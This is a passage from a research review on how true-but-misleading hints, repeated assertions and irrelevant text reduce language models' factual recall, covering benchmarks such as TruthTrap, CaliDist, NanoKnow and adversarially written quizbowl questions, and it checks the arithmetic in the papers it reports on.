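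The two-hop results explain much less about models that reason before answering. If DeepSeek R1 could work out every description and then combine facts as reliably as GPT-4o did with written reasoning (92.8%), its base score of 71% would fall to about 66% on NEI. It actually scored 42%, and a 24-point gap is too large to attribute to sampling error on 100 questions. Much of the gap must come from descriptions that R1 could not work out, descriptions that fit more than one thing, or correct answers that the scoring rejected.

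## True but misleading hints: TruthTrap

A single extra word can change a language model's answer. In 2020 Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze showed this with "misprimed probes", which are fill-in-the-gap statements with a misleading word in front, such as "Talk? Birds can ___". These words easily distracted the models of the time. "Talk?" contains no claim about birds, so a model that completes the sentence with "talk" is reacting to the word alone.

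*TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) gave models something more persuasive than ObfusQA's distractors, a true sentence that supports a wrong answer. Its set has 1,000 four-option questions about Iran in Farsi and English, each with a misleading hint of this kind and an explanation that supports the right answer. In the few ObfusQA answers that Ghosh and colleagues print, no wrong answer to a DI question repeats a distractor. *TruthTrap* lists the hinted answer among the options, so it is easy to count how often a model chooses it.

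One question asks which country the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife was from. The options are Switzerland, Germany, Austria and France. The explanation correctly identifies his first wife as Josephine, a Swiss student whom he married in 1914. The hint is also true, but it describes his second marriage, in 1931, to Margaret Egert, a German student. All the models answered Switzerland when given the explanation, and most answered Germany when given the hint.

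### Writing a hint that is true

GPT-4o searched for 150 Farsi Wikipedia pages on ten subjects, including food, sport and religion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote 15 questions from each page, along with the options, explanations and hints. The prompt called for hints that were true but made a wrong option more attractive. One sample question in the prompt is whether Kerman or West Azerbaijan has more people, with the hint that Kerman is Iran's largest province. Kerman is larger in area but has fewer people.

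Two native Farsi speakers with a background in Iranian studies reduced the 2,250 drafts to 1,000 questions. The first annotator removed questions that were matters of opinion, checked the answers against Wikipedia, and replaced hints that were vague or not misleading enough. For a question about which province grows the most saffron, Claude's hint was that South Khorasan is large and populous and so "must have a large saffron cultivation area". The annotator replaced this with the fact that saffron's birthplace is Qaen county, in South Khorasan. The results therefore show the effect of hints that a person selected to be misleading, and an ordinary related fact would probably mislead models less.

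The second annotator reviewed the finished set and disagreed only about how to classify 23 questions by type. As with ObfusQA, a reviewer who can already see the intended answer may miss an ambiguity. Claude translated the questions into English, and the annotators checked the translations.

Most hints (956) support a particular wrong option. The other 44 are about the correct answer and make it less attractive, usually when the question contains "not".

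### What the hints did to nine models

Shafiei and colleagues tested each model under five conditions. In three, the model answered the question, which was given alone, with the explanation, or with the hint. In the other two, the model saw only the explanation or only the hint and had to label it true, false or uncertain. An appendix adds a sixth condition, in which the model answered the question given both the hint and the explanation.

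The table gives the English results in percent. For the 44 hints about the correct answer, the "hinted" columns count any wrong answer.

| Model (year) | Correct, question alone | Correct, with hint | Hinted option, question alone | Hinted option, with hint | Correct, with hint and explanation | Hint called true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 58.3 | 24.5 | 19.8 | 67.7 | 98.5 | 28.6 |
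| GPT-4o (2024) | 57.4 | 44.0 | 18.0 | 41.6 | 98.5 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 54.0 | 26.4 | 20.7 | 64.2 | 94.6 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 53.0 | 17.0 | 21.1 | 77.4 | 81.8 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B (2025) | 46.7 | 21.9 | 22.4 | 66.1 | 74.7 | 28.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 45.9 | 19.1 | 23.7 | 67.0 | 90.2 | 66.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (2025) | 44.6 | 18.8 | 23.3 | 68.6 | 77.2 | 11.4 |
| Command R7B (2024) | 36.5 | 15.6 | 29.5 | 71.3 | 69.3 | 24.1 |
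| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 36.0 | 15.5 | 25.9 | 70.3 | 57.3 | 77.4 |

On average, the hint cut accuracy from 48.27% to 22.77%, just below the 25% expected from guessing. Models chose the hinted option 22.70% of the time without the hint and 67.13% of the time with it. (The last figure should probably be 66.0%, the average of the nine models' printed scores.) The Farsi averages are very similar, with accuracy falling from 48.38% to 24.70%.

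These falls mean that DeepSeek-V3 kept at most 32% of its correct English answers (17.0/53.0), and Claude at most 42%.

When models did not choose the hinted option, about 66% of their answers were correct, compared with 62% of the answers that avoided the same option when there was no hint. The hints drew answers towards one option but had little effect on the choice among the others, though the models probably avoided the hinted option mostly on questions they were already likely to answer correctly.

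With the explanation, average accuracy rose to 96.77%. The explanation contains the answer, so this result is a poor measure of recall, but it shows that the models could read the questions and match a statement to an option.

### The same GPT-4o result in two places

GPT-4o appears to be misled by the hints much less than the other models, but one of its results must be a mistake. In English with the hint, the paper reports that it chose the correct answer 43.99% of the time and the hinted option 41.58% of the time. The paper gives the same two numbers for GPT-4o in Farsi without a hint. The two sets of results also match in all ten subjects in the appendix, and two separate runs would almost never agree so closely.

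The Farsi figures are probably the wrong ones. If they were right, GPT-4o would have chosen the hinted option 42% of the time before seeing any hint, compared with 16–25% for the other eight models. GPT-4o also changed its Farsi answer in only 22–27% of cases when Shafiei and colleagues added the hint, the lowest rate of any model, as one would expect if the run meant to have no hints already contained them.

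The mistake doesn't affect the main finding. With GPT-4o excluded, average English accuracy still falls from 46.9% to 19.9% when the hints are added, and choices of the hinted option rise from 23.3% to 69.1%. GPT-4o was probably the most resistant to the hints, since it also had the highest accuracy of the nine models on the Farsi questions with hints (40.8%), a figure that appears only once.

### When it is reasonable to follow a hint

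The prompt introduces both the hint and the explanation with the words "Here is a piece of information". People usually add a fact to a question because it helps, so someone who knew nothing about Jamalzadeh would be sensible to trust the hint and choose Germany. Trusting the explanation in the same way gives the right answer almost every time.

Some hints deserve more trust than others. The saffron hint is real evidence for the wrong province, because the birthplace of saffron is a plausible place to find a lot of it. Another question asks when the University of Tehran set up its Institute of Journalism, and with which university's help. Its hint says that Johns Hopkins helped the university establish a doctoral programme in cytopathology. A careful reader should ignore this hint because it has nothing to do with journalism, even though one option pairs Johns Hopkins with the year in the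 hint.

Whether the model already knew the answer matters more. On a four-option question, some correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and picks at random on the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

k = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75

An average accuracy of 48% gives a k of 31%, so the models may have known only 31% of the answers and guessed the rest. If the hints swayed only the guesses, accuracy could not fall below 31%. It fell to 23%, which suggests that the hints also led the models away from some answers they knew.

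That conclusion is uncertain, because a model that doesn't know an answer may still be able to rule out an option. If its guesses are right a third of the time, k falls to 22%, and guesses could account for the whole average drop. For some models the conclusion holds either way. By the second, more cautious estimate, DeepSeek-V3 knew 30% of the answers but got only 17% right with the hint, and Claude knew 37% but got 25% right. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B may not have lost any known answers, even by the first estimate.

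When the prompt included both the misleading hint and the correct fact, the strongest models, Claude and GPT-4o, each scored 98.5%. Their errors with the hint alone therefore can't come from a general inability to tell a first wife from a second. When the correct fact was only in their parameters, they often followed the hint instead.

Smaller models had trouble even with the answer in front of them. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 93% with the explanation alone to 57% with both statements. It chose the hinted option on only about 21% of questions, so roughly half of its errors were something else, and having two statements to compare may have confused it. (This figure assumes that the appendix has swapped two columns for seven of the models, since the printed values are otherwise impossible.)

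Shafiei and colleagues also stress that models follow true hints that they fail to label as true. The nine models labelled only 41% of the English hints true on average, calculated from their individual scores, although the paper reports an average of 45%. Mistral Small 3.1 labelled 11% of them true but chose the hinted option 69% of the time.

This is less contradictory than it sounds, because most of the other ratings were "uncertain", and the models rated only 12% of the hints false. Someone unsure whether Jamalzadeh married a German student can reasonably believe it when told. The models changed their answers after 50% of the hints they had rated uncertain and 38% of those they had rated true. This is probably because a model that has little information about the hint also has little about the subject, and so has no firm answer.

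The test has no neutral hint, such as a true statement about Jamalzadeh that supports none of the four countries, so the loss of accuracy could partly come from the extra text. Extra text alone can't explain the 44-point rise in choices of the hinted option, but naming an option may be enough to attract answers, as "Talk?" did in 2020. A sentence that mentions Germany without linking it to Jamalzadeh's marriage would show how much of the rise comes from naming the country rather than from the fact about his marriage.

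The prompt also required the models to return only the option's number, so they could not reason in writing first. A model that wrote "he married Egert in 1931, but the question is about his first wife" might well notice the trap. Shafiei and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could help but did not test it. Models that reason by default might therefore score much higher.

The main argument for taking the errors seriously, even where following the hint is reasonable, is that people often paste part of a reliable page into a question without realising that the excerpt leaves out the answer. A good reply would point out the omission. TruthTrap accepts only a number, so it can't distinguish a model that would have given this warning from one that was completely misled.

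### Wrong answers stated as fact

A TruthTrap hint suggests a wrong answer without stating it. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead asserted an answer outright and repeated the assertion up to 1,000 times. In one prompt, they asked how many months Joseph Melville Broughton served as a US senator, added "'Five' is true" and then asked for the answer. They tested six open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

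It is natural to expect each repetition to push the model a little further towards the asserted answer. Hu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the push levels off. The reason lies in attention, the part of a model that combines information from earlier words by taking a weighted average. In a simplified version, let q stand for the information from the question and x for the information from one copy of the assertion, with weights u and w. After N copies the average is

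a(N) = (u·q + N·w·x) / (u + N·w)

If the question has ten times the weight of one copy, the assertion makes up half of the average after 10 copies, 91% after 100 and 99% after 1,000. Further copies hardly change anything. The model's preference therefore settles at a fixed value, which may or may not favour the asserted answer:

g = score of the asserted answer − score of the original answer

If g is positive in the limit, enough repetition changes the answer. If it is negative, no amount of repetition will.

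Hu and colleagues describe this limit as dependent on the question, which seems to conflict with their proof. In the proof, as in the simplified formula, the question's share of the average shrinks to zero, so the model would eventually respond almost entirely to the repeated sentence. The differences they observed between questions are real, but they come from runs of at most 1,000 copies, in which some answers changed almost immediately, some only after many repetitions, and some never.

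The title emphasises the answers that resist, but these seem to be a minority. Hu and colleagues used an estimate of g to predict whether each answer would change, and they report two measures of success. One is accuracy and the other is F1, which here is

F1 = 2c / (2c + e)

where c is the share of cases in which the estimate correctly predicted a change and e is the share in which it was wrong. Take the cases where a model was originally right and the assertion was wrong. After 1,000 copies, Falcon3-7B has an accuracy of 84.7%, so e is 15.3%, and an F1 of 91.6%. This gives a c of about 83%, which means that at least 83% of the correct answers gave way.

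The same calculation gives at least 77% for four of the other models and 21% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. For the first five models, the estimate was at most about 6 points more accurate than predicting a change every time.

These results don't show that larger models are equally easy to sway. Some of the six were trained only to continue text, and after repeated statements that "Five" is true, the most natural continuation for such a model is "Five". Dutta and colleagues also found that small models often adopted a false answer, but their simulated user argued for it over several turns.

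### Changed answers as a sign of low confidence

If models give way mostly when they are unsure, then distraction can be used to measure how sure they are. Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, first record a model's answer and its confidence in that answer. They then ask again with a distractor for each of the other possible answers, such as "Wikipedia claims the answer is" followed by one of them. Two quantities summarise the k new responses:

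μ = (1/k) × the sum of the confidences of the responses that changed the answer

δ = |original confidence − average confidence with distractors|

Suppose a model is originally 90% confident. With three distractors its confidence is 80%, 70% and 60%, and it changes its answer only in the last case. Then μ is 0.6/3 = 0.2. The average confidence with distractors is 70%, so δ is also 0.2. The reliability score is

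λ = (1 − μ)/δ = 0.8/0.2 = 4

The full formula adds a tiny constant to δ to avoid division by zero. Jawad and Caragea rescale λ to run from 0 to 10 and use it to reduce the original confidence without changing the answer. They fitted the settings to 200 separate examples.

The formula can be misleading when a model's confidence barely changes. A model that changed its answer every time but stayed 90% confident would have a δ near zero and therefore a very high reliability score.

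Jawad and Caragea tested six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on seven sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was often above 80–90% on questions where answers rarely changed, and much lower where answers changed often. On average, their method reduced expected calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 23% to 7%. For example, a model that is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time has a gap of 20 points.

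Not all of that improvement comes from the distractors. Temperature scaling, a standard method that adjusts all of a model's confidence scores with a single setting, reduced the error for Llama 3.1 8B from 15.2% to 7.4%. "Wikipedia claims" distractors reduced it to 4.4%.

Better evidence comes from testing whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, a randomly chosen right answer from Qwen3 8B had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one 70% of the time without CaliDist and 78% of the time with it. CaliDist lowers each score by a different proportion, depending on how the model responded to the distractors. Lowering every score by the same proportion would not have changed their order, so the improvement suggests that those responses added information about individual questions.

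If this also holds for trivia, many of the answers that changed in TruthTrap were probably weakly held before the hint. To check, researchers could ask each question several times without a hint, changing the order of the options, and then add the hint only to the questions a model answered correctly every time.

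## Irrelevant detail: tests with noise

The hints in TruthTrap support a particular wrong option, whereas much of the text added to ObfusQA's CO questions is noise that doesn't point to any answer. Experiments from 2026 suggest that irrelevant text also lowers recall, with models losing 9% to 40% of their accuracy. The loss depends heavily on the model's training and on how the prompt presents the extra text.

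### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic

Much of the early work on noise used school maths problems. According to *GSM-SEM* (2026), Shi and colleagues added plausible but irrelevant sentences to such problems in 2023, and models often answered wrongly. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues did much the same with a set called GSM-NoOp and reported performance losses of up to 65%.

Newer models lose less when the noise is a separate text. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added unrelated documents or chat histories to problems from AIME 2025, an American school competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 87.7% to 81.3% with a random document and to 83.3% with a random chat. The score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 93.0% to 86.7% with a document and to 85.4% with a chat. The competition has only 30 problems, so each loss amounts to about one or two problems. A separate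 document is also easier to ignore than a stray number inside the problem, so these results don't show that newer models have overcome the GSM-NoOp weakness.

Arithmetic is a poor guide to trivia because an irrelevant number can end up in a calculation, whereas answering a question about who invented the telephone involves no calculation. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) traced the errors that irrelevant clauses cause in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, to the stage at which the model works out which operations to perform. Strengthening some of the attention heads involved (the parts that draw information from earlier words) corrected 51% of the failures.

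### A passage before a plain question

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tested recall more directly in *NanoKnow*. They used nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is public, and kept only questions whose answers they could find in that text. This left 66% of 3,610 Google search questions from Natural Questions and 71% of 10,570 reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD.

They asked a version with 1.9 billion parameters each question twice, first on its own and then with 200 words from a web page. The page was the top keyword search result that did not contain the answer. The table shows accuracy in percent under two scoring rules. One uses a language model as a judge, and the other checks whether the output contains a listed answer.

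| Questions | Scoring | Question alone | With passage | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Judge | 22.6 | 19.4 | 3.2 |
| Natural Questions | Listed answer | 19.8 | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| SQuAD | Judge | 16.9 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| SQuAD | Listed answer | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.1 |

The passage reduced the model's accuracy, as scored by the judge, by a relative 14% on Natural Questions and 9% on SQuAD. The tests had roughly 2,400 and 7,500 questions respectively, so sampling error is unlikely to explain either drop.

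The losses are larger under the listed-answer rule, and twice as large on SQuAD. So the passage probably changed the wording of some correct answers as well as making others wrong. ObfusQA's exact match is stricter than this rule, so it could exaggerate the harm from CO's extra detail in the same way.

Gu and colleagues did not test an unrelated passage of the same length, so the loss could come from the passage's topic or simply from the added text. A page that matches the question's keywords may also mention a plausible wrong answer, which would make it partly a distractor. The model is tiny by current standards, and it answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly even without the passage.

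### Related and unrelated text

Lee and colleagues did compare topics. They tested seven reasoning models from 2025 on eleven sets of tasks, each in four forms: with no added text, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with text a language model wrote to resemble the question. They filtered out added text that might help with the answer.

GPQA comes closest of the eleven sets to a test of recall. Its difficult multiple-choice science questions require knowledge as well as reasoning, and the prompt doesn't supply the facts. The table gives the scores in percent, and the last row gives averages calculated from them.

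| Model | No added text | Random document | Random chat | Related text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.0 | 71.3 | 72.3 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 81.6 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.2 | 75.3 | 65.9 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.0 | 51.6 | 64.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.7 | 39.9 | 59.6 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 30.0 | 17.4 | 17.3 | 27.4 |
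| Average | 70.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 62.3 |

All three kinds of text lowered every model's score. On average, related text did no more harm than unrelated text, and random documents did the most harm. The three smallest models account for most of that difference. For the two Gemini models, R1 and gpt-oss-120b, each kind of text lowered scores by 7 to 9 points on average. GPQA has fewer than 200 questions, so small differences between columns mean little.

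Some of these losses probably have causes other than failed recall. The Llama-based model scored about 17% with unrelated text, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It may often have failed to give a usable answer, for instance by responding to the document instead of the question.

The topic of the added text can matter much more when the model has to find the answer in documents supplied with the question. On MultihopRAG, one such set, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% without added text, 81% with a random document and 33% with related text. DeepSeek R1 showed the opposite pattern, falling from 70% to 41% with a random document but only to 63% with related text. Lee and colleagues report that related text cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average over the eleven sets by 38%, compared with 9% for random documents. That difference comes largely from tasks like MultihopRAG and shouldn't be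 read as a result about recall.

### A learned habit of trusting documents

Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an open model with 80 billion parameters, describes a much larger loss. Yandex's researchers asked factual questions with and without related documents that did not contain the answers. The documents cut accuracy by a relative 30–40%, so a model that scored 70% without them would score 42–49% with them.

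The researchers blame the model's training. The synthetic examples used to teach it to handle long texts included only questions that the accompanying documents could answer, so the model learned to rely on whatever documents it received. When the researchers also trained it on examples with irrelevant documents, the loss fell to 10%.

The test also encourages this reliance. Each prompt starts with four solved examples, and in the version with documents, each example comes with the documents that support its answer. The model therefore sees four questions it can answer from the documents, followed by one it can't. Adding an example in which the documents are useless and the answer comes from general knowledge would show how much of the loss is due to this pattern.

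Lee and colleagues had less success with ordinary fine-tuning on noisy examples. With random documents in the prompt, it lowered Qwen3 4B's average from 35.7 to 21.2. (The model's starting scores here were much lower than in the table above.) Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, worked better, and rewarding correct answers raised the average to 38.1. They report an average of 55.5 after adding a reward for picking out the useful parts of the prompt. However, they use the harmonic mean to calculate averages, and the harmonic mean of the eleven scores they print is 44.6.

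On GPQA, rewarding correct answers raised the same model's score from 22.5% to 31.1%, and the extra reward added only 1.4 points. The small second gain makes sense, because learning to pick out useful passages doesn't help much if the prompt doesn't contain any. The model may also have improved at science questions with or without noise.

GPT-4o scores 46% on ObfusQA's NEI questions and 30% on the CO versions. Based on these results, noise could account for anywhere from about a quarter of that gap to all of it. A relative loss of 9–14%, like nanochat's, would lower the 46% to 40–42%, while a relative loss of 30–40%, like that of Yandex's model, would lower it to 28–32%.

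### Whether longer reasoning helps

Lee and colleagues conclude that models do worse with noise when they reason for longer. They sorted pairs of questions and added texts into five groups by similarity. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the models reasoned for longer. Longer added text did not lead to longer reasoning, so the models were probably using the extra reasoning to check whether similar-looking text was relevant.

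This doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. Students also spend longer on hard exam questions and get more of them wrong, but making them hurry wouldn't raise their marks. A proper test would keep the question and the noise the same and vary only how long the model may reason.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this kind, though without noise in the question. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the repeated sentence. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%.

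A single "Let me think." helped less than longer filler, so the length of the filler must have contributed to the gain. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,048 tokens and declined from 4,096 onwards. A meaningless count from 1 to 300 also helped Gemini 3 Pro with two-hop questions.

So the mere presence of extra text doesn't harm recall. But this filler came after the question, where the model would normally write its own reasoning, and it contained no names or claims to sort through. The noise in a CO question surrounds the clues, and the model has to pick out the relevant parts. Neither study directly tests whether reasoning helps with this, but it may well, since it lets the model identify the telephone before looking for its inventor.

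### When the answer is in the prompt

*The First Drop of Ink* is often relevant to systems that search for documents before answering, but it doesn't test recall, because the prompt always contains the answer. Gao and colleagues placed a passage with the answer among many others, in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They kept the length fixed and varied the share of "hard" passages, which were on the question's topic but lacked the answer. The rest were random Wikipedia passages or repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky.

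Most of the harm came from the first few hard passages. To measure this, the researchers used

drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% hard − accuracy at 10% hard) / (accuracy at 0% hard − accuracy at 100% hard)

The ratio was 0.58 for Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions, with the grass-and-sky sentences as the other filler. It would have been 0.1 if every hard passage did equal harm.

They explain the pattern through attention, which the passages compete for. Leaving out a small term for the instructions, the share that goes to the answer passage is

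α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb)

Here p is the share of hard passages, a is the pull of the filler if all of it is easy, and b is its pull if all of it is hard. In Llama 3.1 8B, b was about 340 times a. When 10% of the filler is hard, those passages therefore have

(0.1 × 340) / (0.1 × 340 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 97%

of the filler's total pull. Adding more hard passages still lowers α, but most of the damage has already happened.

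Prompt length also affected accuracy. Gao and colleagues shortened the prompt from 131,000 tokens to 27,000, either by removing hard passages or by removing random ones. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount with both methods until the prompt was down to 47,000 tokens, so that gain came from the shorter prompt. Removing hard passages was clearly better only at the end, when just 3% of the filler was hard.

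The effect of length can't be carried over to ObfusQA, because a CO question averages only 116 tokens, but the effect of the first few hard passages might have a parallel. A CO question contains clues to its answer rather than the answer itself, and the model has to find them among other details. One red herring close to the topic could do nearly as much harm as several, though this is a guess until someone varies the number of red herrings.

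Gu and colleagues tested the effect of position, again with the answer in the prompt. Their model scored 49.2% on Natural Questions when it received only the passage with the answer. It scored 44.7% with one irrelevant passage between that passage and the question, and 37.8% with four. The model did best when the answer passage was next to the question and worst when there were irrelevant passages on both sides of it. They did not vary the irrelevant passage's position in their closed-book test, so the effect of position on recall is still unknown.

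### Detail that helps

True detail about a subject can make it easier to identify. For example, the year 1876 rules out radio in the telephone question. Related facts may also help a model recall an answer when the question already names its subject. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned in its reasoning and removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, measured by whether at least one of several attempts was correct.

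The model had chosen those facts itself while trying to answer, so they were probably more useful than details that someone adds to make a question harder. Reasoning that contained false facts was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. This suggests that the invented details in some CO questions could lead to wrong answers too, although the false facts may not have caused the errors, since a model that knows little about a subject will tend to get both the facts and the answer wrong.

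In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) varied the amount of detail before a factual prompt. The shortest version of one prompt is "Allan Peiper was born in". A longer version adds that he is a former cyclist who competed in five Tours de France, and the longest begins with one or two further sentences about him. The prompts cover eight kinds of fact, including birthplaces and company headquarters. The researchers gave them to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

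Srinivas and colleagues measured how strongly the models preferred a specific ending, such as "Victoria", to a vague one, such as "his hometown". They don't report accuracy for each amount of detail, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether detail helps recall. More detail strengthened the preference for specific endings, even in prompts about people with invented names, for whom no specific answer is correct. Detail can therefore make a model favor a specific answer without helping it recall the correct one.

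The invented names test ignorance imperfectly because the researchers replaced only the name, so a made-up cyclist kept much of the real one's biography. A model that recognised Peiper from the description would have some reason to answer "Victoria", as it should in an NEI question.

Their preparation of the prompts is a useful example for trivia researchers. They removed "Australian" from the description of Peiper because it hints at the answer. The same rule would have removed "Australian Capital Territory" from the CO question about Canberra.

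When a longer question adds both helpful clues and irrelevant detail, the clues can hide the harm from the detail. Suppose a model identifies 70% of the things described in short questions and recalls the requested fact for 90% of those, for an accuracy of 63%. A longer version adds true clues that raise identification to 80%, which would bring accuracy to 72%. If irrelevant detail then makes the model miss an eighth of the questions it would have answered correctly, accuracy falls back to 63%, the same as on the short version.

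### The control that CO lacks

ObfusQA has no version of the questions that separates the effects of length, irrelevant details and helpful clues. To separate them, researchers could write three more versions of each CO question:

- *Clues only:* the CO question without its irrelevant details.
- *Clues with neutral text:* the same clues with plain filler, which brings the question back to its original length.
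- *Base question with noise:* "Who invented the telephone?" with the CO version's irrelevant details added.

Comparing the clues-only and neutral-text scores would show the effect of length, and comparing the neutral-text and CO scores would show the effect of the content of the irrelevant details. The third version would show whether noise interferes with recall when the model doesn't first have to work out what a description refers to.

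Qu and Gomes used a control like this in arithmetic. They rebuilt GSM-NoOp and made a second set that replaces the distracting clauses with neutral descriptions of the same length, containing the same numbers. If a model does worse on the first set than on the second, the extra length and numbers can't be the reason.

Names in the neutral text probably affect answers to trivia questions the way digits affect answers to arithmetic problems. It would therefore be worth writing that text in two forms, one with no names and one that mentions people of the same kind as the answer without connecting them to the question. For a question about the telephone, the second form could mention a few inventors.

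Such a test would need more than ObfusQA's 256 base questions, because a loss of 3 points, about what nanochat showed on Natural Questions, would be a difference of only eight questions.

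## Questions obscured by human writers: quiz tournaments and BrowseComp

GPT-4o got only 26% of the DI questions in ObfusQA right. Ghosh and colleagues report no human scores, so nobody knows whether a well-read person would do better. Quiz tournaments let us compare people with models, because their questions are also full of indirect references and the people who answer them haven't seen the answers.

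### Clues in order of difficulty

Quizbowl is a competition, mostly for school and university teams, in which a moderator reads out a paragraph of clues about one unnamed answer. The clues run from obscure to easy, and a player can interrupt with an answer at any point. Each clue should fit only one answer, including the first. Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Quizbowl*, give an example about an opera, with roughly these clues:

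1. At the premiere, the librettist played a character whose dying wish is a glass of wine.
2. That character has to ring some bells to summon his love.
3. A man who claims to have killed a serpent gets a padlock on his mouth for lying.
4. The hero must pass a series of tests to rescue a woman.
5. Mozart wrote the opera, and its title refers to an enchanted woodwind instrument.

Two players who both answer "The Magic Flute" would get the same mark on an ordinary test, but the point at which they interrupt the question can separate them. A player who interrupts after the first clue must know that Emanuel Schikaneder wrote the libretto and sang Papageno, though the question names neither Schikaneder nor Papageno. A player who waits for the last clue only has to know the titles of Mozart's operas.

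It also reflects how willing a player is to take risks. Under common quizbowl rules, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong interruption costs 5. With a probability p of being right, the expected gain is

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

which is positive once p exceeds one third. One player may interrupt at that point while another, who knows just as much, waits to be certain. With a model, researchers can avoid the problem by stopping after every clue and requiring a guess.

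The writers also order the clues by how hard people find them, so an early answer from a model isn't always a sign of deep knowledge. *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) describes a question about *Madama Butterfly* that mentions the aria "Un Bel Di" in its first sentence. Few people know every aria by name, but a simple program can look this one up. The word "martensite" appeared only in questions about steel, so a program could answer them by spotting that word.

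### Rewording a question until the program fails

Wallace and colleagues built a tool to help trivia writers avoid such giveaways. While a writer typed a question, the tool showed a program's five best guesses and highlighted the words that had influenced it most. The writer could then change those words until the program gave a wrong answer or needed more clues to find the right one.

In one example, a writer began a question about Brahms with a clue about Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who showed Brahms the music behind his *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*. The program immediately got the answer. The writer saw that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, so he or she replaced it with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein" and added a detail about who might have composed the theme. The program then guessed Chopin. When the title of the *Variations* later led the program back to Brahms,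 the writer put the title in German.

This change is much like ObfusQA's NEI, except that a person made it and could see which name mattered. The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 aimed at a program that searches text for matching words and 406 at a small neural network.

The researchers then checked that people could still answer the new questions. Experienced players heard 60 of them mixed with 60 standard questions from a national high school championship. They answered 89.7% of the new questions correctly and 84.2% of the standard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). They also interrupted the new questions earlier, with 41.6% of the text still to come, compared with 28.3% for the standard ones.

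The programs did much worse. A neural network that the writers had not targeted fell from 54.1% on standard questions to 32.4% on those written to fool the search program. The best quizbowl system of the time lost a live match to a strong human team 300–30, though it had beaten a comparable team 475–200 on standard questions.

The human results make it very unlikely that badly worded questions caused the whole drop, a possibility that nobody can rule out for ObfusQA. But they don't show that the programs failed to recall facts they had learned. In a sample of 100 questions, 38% used paraphrases, 25% required several steps of reasoning, and 26% contained clues that the programs had never seen, though a question could belong to more than one group. A program that fails on an unfamiliar clue may never have learned the fact.

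A question that is hard for one model may not be hard for others. The questions written against the search program were also hard for the neural networks, but those written against the neural network had little effect on the search program. Later models overcame most of the difficulty. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 answered 80% of the questions in this set correctly after only 60% of the clues. The questions had been public for years by then, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training.

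### Measuring the gap between people and models

A set of questions can stop being harder for models than for people without anyone noticing. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure of this called AdvScore. It uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers:

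P(correct) = σ(γ(β − θ))

Here β is the test-taker's skill and θ is the question's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and gives 50% when skill equals difficulty. The parameter γ measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. It should be close to zero for "What is a capital of Georgia?", where the answer could be Atlanta or Tbilisi, because skill doesn't help anyone guess which one the writer meant.

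For each question, the researchers calculate a margin μ. This is the chance that a skilled person answers correctly minus the chance that a skilled model does, where "skilled" means above the average of one's own group. The score is then

AdvScore = μ/(1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

where δ is how much the best human players differ in their estimated chances of answering correctly, which the researchers treat as a sign of ambiguity. The other term, κ, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for questions that reveal more about skill. A positive score means that the question is harder for models than for people.

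The penalty for ambiguity can lower a score by a third at most, because δ is an average deviation between probabilities and can't exceed 0.5. A vague question will still get a high score if most people happen to read it as the writer did and most models read it another way.

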